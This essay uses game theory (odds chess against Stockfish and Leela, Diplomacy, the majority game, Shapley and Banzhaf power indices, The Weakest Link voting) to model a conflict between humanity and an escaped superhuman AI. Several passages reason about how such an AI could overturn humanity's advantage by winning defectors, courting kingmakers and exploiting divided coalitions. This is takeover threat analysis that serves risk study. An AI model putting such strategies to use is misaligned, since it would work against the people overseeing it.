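# Multiplayer games, coalitions and kingmaking as models for an AI facing a divided humanity

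## What do handicap games between two players leave out?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the other parties choose. Chess has two players. Board games such as Diplomacy have more, as do elections and most large wars, so two players can combine against a third, change partners or sell their help. People who write about the risks of advanced AI often use games to model a conflict between humanity and an AI system that reasons better than any human, and a common choice is chess, with humanity as one player. But humanity consists of states, companies and people whose interests conflict, so games with several players may be a better guide to how such a conflict would go.

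The argument from chess rests on handicap games, in which a much stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the first move to try to make the contest even. Players call this giving odds. At queen odds, the stronger player starts without a queen.

To say how much a missing piece is worth, one needs a measure of skill, and chess players use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

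E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating, 0.76 with a lead of 200 points and 0.91 with a lead of 400. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a master is rated about 2200 and the best humans exceed 2800. Chess websites use their own scales, and a player's rating on Lichess, a free site, is usually higher than their FIDE rating.

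### An amateur with an extra queen

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, put his FIDE rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, at 3549. With those ratings, the Elo formula gives him one win in about 1.3 million games. He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at Lichess's highest level. A pawn conventionally counts as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full side has 39 points.

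| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points, human to engine | What happened | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | Lost one game in ten | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | Lost, won, lost, won | about 50% |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | Some 20 losses before a draw, then about 30 more games before a win | about 2% |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every time | 0% |

With the extra queen, titotal avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, a lead of 39 points to 30 has become 27 to 18, so an advantage of 30% has grown to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The rook helped far less than its five points suggest because it starts in a corner, and by the time he could use it, Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference. The samples are small (the figure for two bishops seems to rest on four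 games), but the gap between 90% and 2% is too wide to be luck.

A material lead is also worth more to a better player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose the extra material. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen.

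titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles held that the details of such a fight hardly matter, since nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that he could beat a far superior opponent if he started a queen ahead. He argued that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and that the imbalance could be enormous if people discover a rogue AI early. He added that a weaker AI under human control might defeat a much cleverer one that had escaped.

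He conceded that the experiment doesn't show what would be equivalent to a queen in a real conflict, and that it would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. He also granted that the real world has secret information, many more possible strategies, new technology, and "defections and betrayal", all of which favour the more intelligent side.

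### Engines trained to give odds

Chess players first objected that Stockfish is poorly suited to odds games. Its search looks for the move that does best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so the search does little to favor the line in which an amateur would go wrong. A human master who gives odds keeps the pieces on the board and makes the position messy. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than creating and keeping tension, even if that means losing a few more pawns. So titotal had measured how much material it takes to beat an engine that doesn't try to make its opponent go wrong.

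Volunteers around Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, have built engines to play humans at a handicap. Kaufman describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. One neural network plays with the handicap against another that imitates human play, for 100,000 to 500,000 games, and learns which positions people misplay.

The search also had to change. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a version of Leela at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the usual search, it won 23% of games at 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 and only 25% at 20,000. The deepest search did worse than the middle one because it finds the refutation of each trap and then discards the trap, even though a human opponent would have fallen into it. Joshi's method explores the opponent's replies for a small number of visits, then samples replies in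 the proportions visited so far. The simulated opponent therefore stays fallible while the engine's own calculation deepens. Win rates rose to 37%, 58% and 82% at the same three settings, and the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

The results are very different from titotal's. According to a post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a human needed a FIDE rating of about 2350, more than a thousand points above titotal's, to score more than half against Leela at queen odds in blitz, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, drew a match at queen odds in bullet, which is faster than blitz. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost in blitz by 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. In March 2026 the project offered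 $300 to the first strong titled player to win a match of 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the human's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters and nine international masters failed, and that only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

Blitz favours the machine, though. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that the results prove little because people make blind errors at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that one should expect a bot's rating to fall by several hundred points at long time limits. A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 was a better test. Players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and competed for prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12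 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that at rook odds Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Many of them were teenagers, whose ratings tend to lag behind their strength. Every human who won played almost perfectly by Stockfish's standards. The organisers estimated that a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play Leela evenly in slow chess at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds.

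The online statistics are weaker evidence of the engine's strength than the tournament results. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects the games of the bot that gives up two or more pieces, suggests that people leave a handicap once they win at it but keep playing when they lose, and that they hurry because Leela moves fast. Both habits would make the engine look stronger than it is.

After these corrections titotal's principle still holds, but with a very different number. With correct play the side with the extra queen wins, so Leela depends on human mistakes, and at queen odds the mistake usually has to be fairly obvious. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to it at queen odds in blitz and generally wins when he has more time. But a handicap that let a casual player win nine games in ten against one superhuman engine gives a strong master only a roughly even match in blitz against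 an engine that models human mistakes. Anyone who sets the threshold by watching an AI that does not model its opponents will set it too low, perhaps much too low. Even the Leela bots learned from average human play and do not model the particular person they are playing.

### One hand for all the pieces

Better engines change the results of handicap games, but not how those games represent the conflict. One player still moves every piece on the human side. The pieces have no interests of their own, so an opponent cannot bribe or frighten a rook into standing aside or defecting. Chess is also a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither side can make an offer that the other should accept.

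titotal did put defection on his list of things that favour the cleverer side. Yet the scenario in which he found humanity's advantage overwhelming has all the world's militaries combined against the AI. His conclusion needs that combination, because resources count in full only if the people who hold them use them together.

With queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material to the AI's 30. If one of the human's rooks refused to move for the whole game, the lead would shrink to 34 to 30, and if it changed sides, the human would be behind, 34 to 35. A defecting piece counts twice because one side loses it and the other gains it, so a lead of L points vanishes when pieces worth L/2 change sides. Here that is 4.5 points, or under 12% of the human's army. Chess points are a crude stand-in for factories and soldiers, and people or machines that serve the AI could also desert it. Still,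 a lead that looks safe against any amount of skill at chess could disappear without the AI outplaying anyone. Persuading a tenth of the other side may be far easier or far harder than beating all of it, and we can't learn which from chess.

Two-player handicap games leave out coalitions, kingmaking and leader-bashing, which need at least three players. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their moves, with or without an enforceable agreement. A kingmaker is a player who can no longer win but whose choice decides who does. Leader-bashing is the tendency of trailing players to attack whoever is ahead. It would work against an AI that people recognised as the leader, but the AI could court a kingmaker. How much a skilled player can still guarantee when others may form coalitions is a mathematical question.

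### The rules of Diplomacy

These patterns are easiest to see in Diplomacy, which is also the game AI researchers have studied most closely for its negotiation. Allan Calhamer completed it in 1954. Under the sixth edition of the rules, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), seven players play the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. They draw their countries at random, and the rest of the game involves no luck.

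The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which starts with four of each. The other twelve centres start unoccupied. Players count their centres after each autumn turn. Those who have lost centres must disband units, and those who have gained centres may build new units. A player who loses every centre and unit is out.

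All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same province, neither moves. To dislodge a defender, a player needs a second unit that gives up its own move to support the attack. In Calhamer's example, an army marches from Brest into Picardy with the support of a fleet in the English Channel, arrives with strength two and drives out a lone defender. A unit may support another power's units, so two players who cooperate can take ground that neither could take alone.

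In Diplomacy, players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one, and they may go off in pairs to talk in secret. They may lie. "Nothing said is binding" (Calhamer, 1975, *Introduction to Diplomacy*), and written agreements aren't binding either. All the players then write their orders privately and reveal them at the same moment, so nobody learns whether an ally has kept a promise until it is too late to respond that turn.

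In Diplomacy, a player who holds 18 of the 34 centres wins outright, which is called a solo win. Otherwise all the survivors can agree to a draw, which they share equally, so a power with one centre left gets as much as a power with seventeen. Groups with less time can stop after a set number of turns or hours and give victory to whoever has the most centres. A solo win is hard to reach by force. At the start any one power has three units (Russia has four) against about nineteen in other hands, a far worse ratio than Stockfish faced in titotal's handicap games. The eventual winner overcomes it by getting some of those units to fight the others.

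Calhamer wrote that many Diplomacy players attack whichever country is currently strongest, so some deliberately stay just behind the leader. The leader in turn may court the small powers to keep the opposition divided. A losing player may act as kingmaker, threatening to hand their supply centres to your rival unless you help them. Calhamer called this a suicide threat and thought there was no certain answer to it.

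Diplomacy has two main forms. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely, as in the printed rules. In no-press Diplomacy, they submit orders without exchanging messages, but they can still cooperate. For example, a player can offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's attack without being asked.

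## Why does a third player change what skill can guarantee?

A player's security level in a game is the payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. In a two-player zero-sum game, two perfect players get exactly their security levels, as John von Neumann proved in 1928 with the minimax theorem.

Suppose a raider can attack one of two depots, one holding 3 units of goods and the other 1 unit, and a guard can protect only one. If the guard always protects the larger depot, the raider can take 1 unit from the smaller one every time. The guard does better by choosing at random and protecting the larger depot three times in four. A raid on the larger depot then takes 3 units a quarter of the time, and a raid on the smaller one takes 1 unit three quarters of the time, so both average 0.75 units. If the raider also chooses at random and attacks the larger depot one time in four, the raids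 average 0.75 units wherever the guard stands. So 0.75 is both the most the raider can guarantee and the least the guard can hold the raider to.

In general, let x and y be the two players' strategies, including random mixtures, and let u(x, y) be the average amount that the first player wins from the second. Then

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee. The middle is the lowest result the second player can hold them to. The value of the game is v. If the first player has a perfect strategy, they don't have to predict what the opponent will do, because nothing the opponent does can push their average result below v.

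In chess, v is a win, a draw or a loss, depending on the starting position. For a player who starts a queen down, it is a loss. From an even position, perfect play never loses, which helps explain why self-play, in which an AI trains against copies of itself, works so well in chess. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues write in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that in any finite, balanced two-player zero-sum game, some self-play methods will converge on a strategy that nobody can beat on average. They add that this guarantee does not hold in games where the AI has to cooperate with people.

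### When any two of three can take the prize

Suppose that three players, A, B and C, can win a prize of 1, and that any two of them can agree on how to split it and leave the third with nothing. Game theorists call this the majority game. Each player's security level is 0, however well they reason or negotiate, because the other two can always make a deal without them.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' security levels add up to the total payoff. In the majority game, the three players' security levels add up to 0 while the prize is 1, so the whole prize depends on who sides with whom.

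Choosing at random doesn't help either. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), described a version in which each player secretly names one of the others. Two players who name each other gain half a unit each, and the third loses one unit. If B and C name each other, A loses whichever name A writes down. The gains and losses still add up to zero, as they do in chess, so the minimax guarantee fails only because there is a third player.

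This version has several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. In one, A and B name each other, and in another, B and C do. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least their equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Here, A can follow the first equilibrium and still lose because B and C are following the second.

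No division of the prize is stable in the majority game. Suppose A and B agree to take half each. C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, and both are then better off. A, who now has nothing, can offer C 0.5 and keep 0.5, and both of them gain. B can then undercut A in the same way. To stop this, every pair would have to receive at least 1 already, since that is what any pair could take by itself:

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1

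Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the players would need a prize of at least 1.5. The core of a game is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by breaking away, and in the majority game it is empty.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution was a set of three divisions. In each, two players each get half and the third gets nothing. Any other division gives at least two players less than half, and both would gain by splitting the total evenly between themselves. The mathematics doesn't determine which pair will form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also found solutions in which one player receives a small fixed amount while the other two bargain over the rest, and they interpreted these as accepted standards of behaviour in a society.

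Skill still matters in such a game, since a persuasive player may end up in the winning pair more often than the others. But a skilled player still needs another player to agree, and the other two may shut out someone they regard as too clever. A perfect Diplomacy player would be just as vulnerable, since the other six powers could almost certainly eliminate it if they all attacked from the first turn.

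### Pivotal players and kingmakers

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to measure what each player's support is worth on average, even when no division is stable. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, describes this measure, the Shapley value, as a sort of average outcome, or an estimate before the game begins of what each player can expect.

Imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time, in a random order, and that each player receives whatever the coalition gains at the moment they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. If there are n players and W(S) is what a coalition S can win, player i gets

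φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ W(S with i) − W(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. As *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) sets out, this is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the whole, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, players with identical roles get equal shares, and when two games are combined each player's shares add.

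In a vote, W is 1 for a coalition with enough votes to win and 0 for any other. In each order of joining, exactly one player is pivotal, turning a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's share of power is then the fraction of orders in which they are pivotal, which political scientists call the Shapley–Shubik index.

Take two votes among A, B and C, each with 100 votes in all and 51 needed to win:

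| Order of joining | Pivotal when A, B and C have 49, 49 and 2 | Pivotal when they have 50, 49 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |
| Share of power | 2/6, 2/6, 2/6 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

If A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them have a majority. This is the majority game again, so C has as much power as A or B. If one vote moves from C to A, A's power doubles and B's halves. B still has 49 votes but now has no more power than C, who has one.

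The two cases also differ in whether C can be a kingmaker, which requires at least two parties that could win with its help. Suppose the prize is an office that only A or B can hold. With 2 votes, C can give it to either of them, so they have to compete for C's support. With 1 vote, C can make A win but not B, because B's 49 votes plus C's 1 make only 50. C then has only A to bargain with, and A can go to B instead.

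If the prize is divisible, A's position with 50 votes is stronger still, because the only division in the core gives A everything. If A promised B any share, C could offer to join for less, and both A and C would gain. B and C can prevent this only by refusing to make separate deals. A's Shapley value is 4/6 rather than 1 because in two of the six orders A joins first and the next player completes the majority.

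A small player may also have no power at all. Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972 but no influence on any result, as Petróczy (2025) notes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with 12 needed to pass a decision. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries' votes in favour added up to 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

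These shares are averages, and in the majority game the average doesn't match any deal that two players would strike. Each player's value is a third, but a player in a winning pair that splits the prize equally gets half, and the player left out gets nothing. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* shows that in larger majority games, if the prize grows in step with the number of players, each player's average stays the same while the uncertainty around it rises, because each player is pivotal less often.

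In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that people make coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). He derived this for zero-sum games in which players are rational, have perfect information and can pay each other for support. The winners' gains in such a game come from the losers, so an unnecessary member leaves one fewer loser to take from and adds one more winner to share with. In the vote with 49, 49 and 2, the two big players would have only 2 votes' worth of resources to take if they joined forces, while a big player who joined with the small one would have 49. Riker's principle therefore favours coalitions that include the smallest party.

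The words "as they believe" matter because people who are unsure how much support they need will recruit extra allies as insurance. Real governments often depart from the principle, some by including parties they don't need and others, as in Denmark for most of the past fifty years, by governing without a majority of their own. The principle also applies only to the moment of winning, after which some members of a coalition may no longer need the others.

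### One large bloc facing many small voters

A conflict involving all of humanity would have far more than three players, most of them tiny. According to Neyman's survey, when every voter is small, a group's share of power is close to its share of the votes. So if people who act separately hold 40% of the votes between them, they have about 40% of the power.

The result changes if those 40% act as one player. *Values of Large Games II* (1978), by Shapley and the mathematician John Milnor, models votes in which a few major players face a continuous mass of minor ones, called an ocean to suggest "the total lack of order or cohesion that is assumed". *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025), by Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, applies the same model to groups of cryptocurrency holders who pool their coins, and gives a short derivation.

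Let one bloc have a share w of the votes, no more than half, and let the ocean have the other 1 − w. The ocean arrives gradually, and the bloc arrives at a random moment, when the votes already in the coalition are equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 − w. The bloc is pivotal if that amount is less than one half but at least one half minus w. This range has length w, so the probability is

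w / (1 − w)

A bloc with 10% of the votes therefore has 11% of the power, a bloc with 20% has 25%, a bloc with a third has half, and a bloc with 40% has two thirds. But if the other 60% vote as one, they have a majority without the bloc, and it has no power.

Suppose that half of the scattered 60% form their own bloc, with 30% of all votes. By the formula that Kiayias and colleagues give for two large players, the 40% bloc's power falls from 2/3 to 4/9. The new bloc has only 1/9, less than the 1/6 its members had between them when they were scattered. The 30% who stayed out gain, from 1/6 to 4/9, because the two blocs now compete for their votes. If the organisers keep recruiting, their bloc must reach about 38% of all votes, almost as much as its rival, before its members have more power than they would if scattered. People who cared mainly about their own share of the winnings would prefer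 to let somebody else organise, but those who cared mainly about stopping the 40% bloc would still have a reason to join.

### What the power indices assume

The w/(1 − w) formula depends mainly on the assumption that every order of joining is equally likely. In a large crowd, the fraction that has joined before the bloc is then equally likely to be anything from none to all. If the bloc has 20% of the votes and the crowd has 80%, the bloc decides the result when between three eighths and five eighths of the crowd has already joined, which happens a quarter of the time.

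Now suppose each member of the crowd tosses a coin to decide whether to join. In a large crowd, close to half will join almost every time, so the bloc will decide almost every vote. If the whole crowd moves together instead, either everyone joins or nobody does, and the bloc never decides anything. So the same 20% of the votes can carry none of the power, a quarter of it or nearly all of it, depending on how strongly the other voters' choices are correlated.

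The coin-tossing assumption leads to a rival measure, the Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) contrasts the Shapley–Shubik index, which treats every order of joining as equally likely, with the Banzhaf index, which treats every coalition as equally likely. The two often give similar answers in small votes. With 50, 49 and 1 votes, the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. They diverge when there are many small voters. For a bloc with 20% of the votes, Petróczy puts the Banzhaf share at 48% with 50 small voters and 99.9% with 300, while the Shapley–Shubik share stays at about 25%.

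The sociologist James Coleman objected to the equal-orders assumption in 1971. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, explains that the assumption gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With five players, for example, the chance that a given player arrives first is 1/5, while the chance that they arrive just after one particular pair is only 1/30. Coleman saw little reason to think of a vote as a queue. He also objected to treating a victory as a prize that the winners divide. Most votes decide whether a group will do something, and the consequences fall on winners and losers alike.

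Other work has relaxed the assumption. Shapley (1977), in *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization*, developed a version of his index, first proposed by Guillermo Owen, in which ideological differences make some voters more likely than others to end up in the same coalition. Hart, in *Values of Mixed Games*, found that games with both large players and an ocean generally have infinitely many values, which correspond to different ways of placing the large players in the ocean. Placing them uniformly at random gives the w/(1 − w) formula. Both indices also assume that the number of votes needed to win is known, which is true in a parliament but not in a war.

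Leech tested the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices on shareholder votes in a large sample of British companies, where case studies and market experience give some independent evidence of who is in control. He reasoned that a shareholder who effectively controls a company should have an index close to 1, and that a large holding should count for more when the other shares are widely scattered than when a few people hold them. The Banzhaf index fitted these criteria much better. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe power itself, but it suggests that w/(1 − w) understates the power of a large bloc when the people facing it don't coordinate. The finding may not carry over to governments deciding whether to resist a common threat, because they watch one another closely and sign treaties, while small shareholders seldom have much reason to talk to one another.

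## How often do the best players win when many are playing?

In the majority game, two players can always leave the third with nothing, however clever the third is. Patchy records of real games give some idea of how often this happens to strong players.

Seven equally good players would each win one game of Diplomacy in seven, or 14.3%, if every game had an outright winner. Many games end in draws, so the average rate of outright wins is lower. If 59% of games had an outright winner, it would be 8.4%. Counting a draw as a win shared equally among the survivors brings the average back to 14.3%.

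A strong player's win rate falls as the number of opponents grows, even if nobody gangs up on them, because any one of the opponents may play unusually well. One way to extend the Elo formula to more players is to make each player's chance of winning proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is their rating. A player rated 400 points above every opponent would then win 91% of games against one opponent, 83% against two, 77% against three and 62.5% against six. So a champion with that lead who won about 60% of seven-player games would be doing roughly as well as the formula predicts. Only a much lower rate would need another explanation, such as luck, draws or coalitions.

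### Records of Diplomacy and Catan

Reliable win rates for leading Diplomacy players against good human opponents are hard to find. The World Diplomacy Database lists 11,381 boards, 9,974 of them from tournaments. But calculating a champion's win rate would mean collecting all of that player's games, including the defeats, and adjusting for who the opponents were.

Rankings often measure something other than how often a player wins. *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* describes a Hall of Fame in which the average player earned 0.7 points per completed game, and estimates that such a player would need about 133 games to catch Dan Shoham, then at the top. That implies Shoham had roughly 93 points, but the total doesn't show whether he won unusually often or just played a lot.

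The clearest individual record comes from games against bots, which are an easier setting. In *What is the best country in bot games?*, a thread on the online Diplomacy site webDiplomacy, a player reported winning 52 of 133 such games outright, having played 19 with each country. That is 39.1%, nearly three times the one-in-seven baseline. People might combine against a leader more readily than those bots did, so the same player may win less often against humans.

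Solos seem to be much rarer among good human players. A player in another webDiplomacy thread, *How often do games draw?*, wrote that a solo is very rare if everybody plays well, and that most draws have three or four survivors. Draws between two are uncommon because two players with 17 centres each are both one centre from winning, so a single mistake by one lets the other win. When Richard Sweat won a Diplomacy tournament in 2025 with a solo as Turkey, the game's publisher, Renegade Game Studios, called his performance dominating in its report *Diplomacy at The World Series of Board Gaming 2025!* (2025).

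By contrast, a table of results by country in *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* implies that almost 59% of games ended in a solo. A moderator replied that this was nothing like their experience. The table and the moderator could both be right about different groups of players, because beginners presumably fail to stop a leader more often than experts do.

Catan is a trading and building game, usually for three or four people, so an average player wins between a quarter and a third of games. Reliable win rates for its best players are hard to find. In *Leaderboard/ranking of all players based on stats*, marcvander, a user of the online Catan site Colonist, asked for a public ranking by win percentage, and the site marked the request as under consideration.

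### Countries, draws and kingmakers

A Diplomacy player who draws a bad country starts at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the other players' hostility. The player with 133 games against bots won 12 of 19 as Turkey, 11 of 19 as Italy and only 3 of 19 as Austria. Yet in the Hall of Fame article, Italy has the lowest average points of any country and France has the highest. In the disputed forum table, Russia and Turkey each won outright in about 11% of games. A country's strength therefore seems to depend a lot on who is playing the others.

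Drawing a bad country can ruin one game, but over a long career everybody gets good and bad ones. Luck of this kind, like the dice in Catan, brings a strong player's win rate closer to the average, but unlike leader-bashing, it doesn't depend on who is ahead.

Agreed draws also hurt strong players by ending games before their skill has had time to show. In *How often do games draw?*, a player who had flown nine hours to Carnage 2019, a face-to-face tournament, complained about this. The game starts in 1901, and the nine games the player listed all ended between 1903 and 1907. One vote against a draw was enough to keep a game going, and this player had cast the only vote against stopping in 1904. Another player said he blocked a draw at about the same stage only because he needed a higher score to win the tournament.

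Other draws come at the end of a long fight. *The Statistician*, which compares the lengths of Diplomacy games, found that draws take about as long as solos. Draws were expected to take longer, because a draw is often a failed attempt at a solo, and play can continue for many game years after the draw has become inevitable. A draw that follows a failed solo attempt may well be the result of successful leader-bashing. But a count of draws mixes these games with the ones that people stopped early for reasons unrelated to the game.

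The threat that Calhamer called suicide also keeps draws large. In a 2020 post in *How often do games draw?*, a player called RoganJosh worked out when it should succeed. Suppose that one large power and three small ones are heading for a four-way draw, worth a quarter of a win to each. Two of the small powers could eliminate the third and take a third of a win each. But the victim may respond by throwing the game to the large power, which would leave everybody else with nothing. If that succeeds with probability p, each attacker can expect

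(1 − p) / 3

which is more than a quarter only if p is below a quarter. If the large power needs to guess right once between two equally likely moves, p is a half, and the attack is a bad bet. If it needs to guess right twice, p is a quarter, and the attackers do equally well either way.

A player who cannot win may survive by being able to choose the winner. This can hurt or help the leader. If the small powers judge the threat correctly, they leave one another alone, and the leader ends up with a quarter of a win. If they misjudge it, the doomed player may hand the leader a solo win. It isn't clear which effect is larger in practice, so kingmaking can't simply be counted among the things that hold strong players back.

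Reputation might hurt the best players more when many are playing. Six Diplomacy players who recognise a champion can agree to attack before the champion has done anything, whereas a chess champion's opponent has nobody to combine with. In a tournament, players also have a reason to care about results on other boards, because helping a front-runner at one table changes the standings for everyone.

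### Do people sabotage the ablest?

Economists have studied a similar problem in competitions for promotion. A promotion goes to whoever does best relative to the others, so employees can get ahead by damaging a rival's work as well as by improving their own. Chen (2003) modelled such contests mathematically in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* and found that abler people attract more attacks, so the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. In some models of this type, the attacks make everyone's chances equal and luck decides who wins.

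Amegashie and Runkel (2005) reached a different result in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, which models an elimination contest where contestants can sabotage someone they would only meet in a later round. With certain mixtures of ability, only the most able contestant uses sabotage, to remove dangerous rivals before having to face them.

There is some field evidence that competitors mostly sabotage those stronger than themselves. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter studied 1,422 judo fights from before and after a 2009 rule change that led to a large increase in sabotage. They found that less qualified fighters were more likely to use sabotage and more qualified fighters were more likely to be its targets. But a judo fight has only two people, so the finding does not show that several competitors would pick the strongest as their common target.

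### Votes on a quiz show

*The Weakest Link* comes closer to that. In the original British version, nine strangers take turns answering general knowledge questions to build a shared pot of money. After each of seven rounds, they vote secretly and simultaneously to remove one player. The last two compete head to head, and the winner takes the whole pot. Early on, contestants want strong teammates who will add to the pot. Near the end, each would rather face a weak opponent in the final, so one might expect them to vote out the strongest.

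Pogrebna and Blavatskyy (2009), in *Coordination, Focal Points and Voting in Strategic Situations*, analysed 100 BBC episodes with 900 contestants. In 73 episodes, one contestant received at least three more votes than anyone else in the first round, and in 66 of those this was the weakest contestant. By the fifth round, this happened in only 19 episodes, and the votes went against the weakest contestant in 12 of them.

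The last vote, with three contestants left, is where the incentive to remove the strongest should be greatest:

| Result of the last vote | Share of 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| Two contestants voted against the strongest | 23% |
| Two voted against the second strongest | 32% |
| Two voted against the weakest | 37% |
| One vote against each | 8% |

If the contestants had voted at random, each of the three would have lost about equally often. Even here the strongest lost least often, though only the difference in losses between the strongest and the weakest is too large to attribute to chance.

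Shows in other countries had similar results. Février and Linnemer (2001), in *Strengths of the "Weakest Link"?*, watched all 36 episodes broadcast in France in the summer of 2001. Contestants never removed the best performer in the first two votes. They did so five times in the last vote, but in two of those cases all three contestants had answered equally well. Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh (2003), in *Games and Discrimination*, covered 103 American episodes and found that a contestant's share of correct answers mattered less and less to the voters as a show went on. But contestants were never more likely to remove the strongest player than the weakest. *Games and Discrimination* therefore disputes the economist Steven Levitt's assumption that the incentive to keep strong players reverses during the game, and points out that even the last two contestants add to the pot together before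 they compete.

But when the weakest of the last three contestants was voted out in the British episodes, the second strongest won the final only 23% of the time. Even so, second-ranked contestants voted against the strongest in just 38% of episodes. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy suggest that they overrated a small chance of winning a large prize.

Another reason, according to Février and Linnemer, is that attacking the leader is risky without a firm agreement. Suppose A is the strongest of three, and B and C would both gain by removing A. If B votes against A, C votes against B, and A votes against C, each receives one vote. Under the French rules the best performer breaks ties, so A decides who leaves and has a reason to choose B, who voted against A. Contestants couldn't agree on their votes beforehand, and the host kept urging them to remove the weakest. Diplomacy players can talk before they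 attack, and many already believe in attacking the leader, so the show's results may not apply to them.

Tie-breaking rules seem to matter in general. In *Strategic Voting in TV Game Show "The Weakest Link"*, Yuan found that votes among three contestants matched the predictions of game theory when contestants could easily work out who would break a tie. When they couldn't, they coordinated in naive ways. British contestants also held grudges, and in almost every round they were more likely to vote against people who had voted against them earlier.

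### Does it pay to look weaker?

The French contestants on the quiz show answered whenever they could, and the group removed the weakest, which is evidence against the idea that the best players win by hiding their strength. This behavior matches one of two equilibria in Février and Linnemer's model of the show. In the other, everyone expects the group to remove the best performer, so nobody wants to be the best, nobody answers correctly, and the pot stays empty.

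Contestants seem to exaggerate their ability when they choose between securing the money built up so far and risking it on the next question. Haan, Los and Riyanto (2011), in *Signaling strength?*, found that better decisions would have raised average earnings by at least 17%. They concluded that contestants were trying to convince the others that they were abler than they were, rather than being overconfident. Being just behind the leader didn't help either, since the British contestants removed the second strongest somewhat more often than the strongest, though that difference could be chance.

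All this suggests that contestants on this show don't usually win by hiding their skill, since good answers protect them through the early votes. Being ahead brings no such protection in Diplomacy, so the players Calhamer describes, who stay just behind the leader, may be right to do so. Testing this would take records of many games by the same players.

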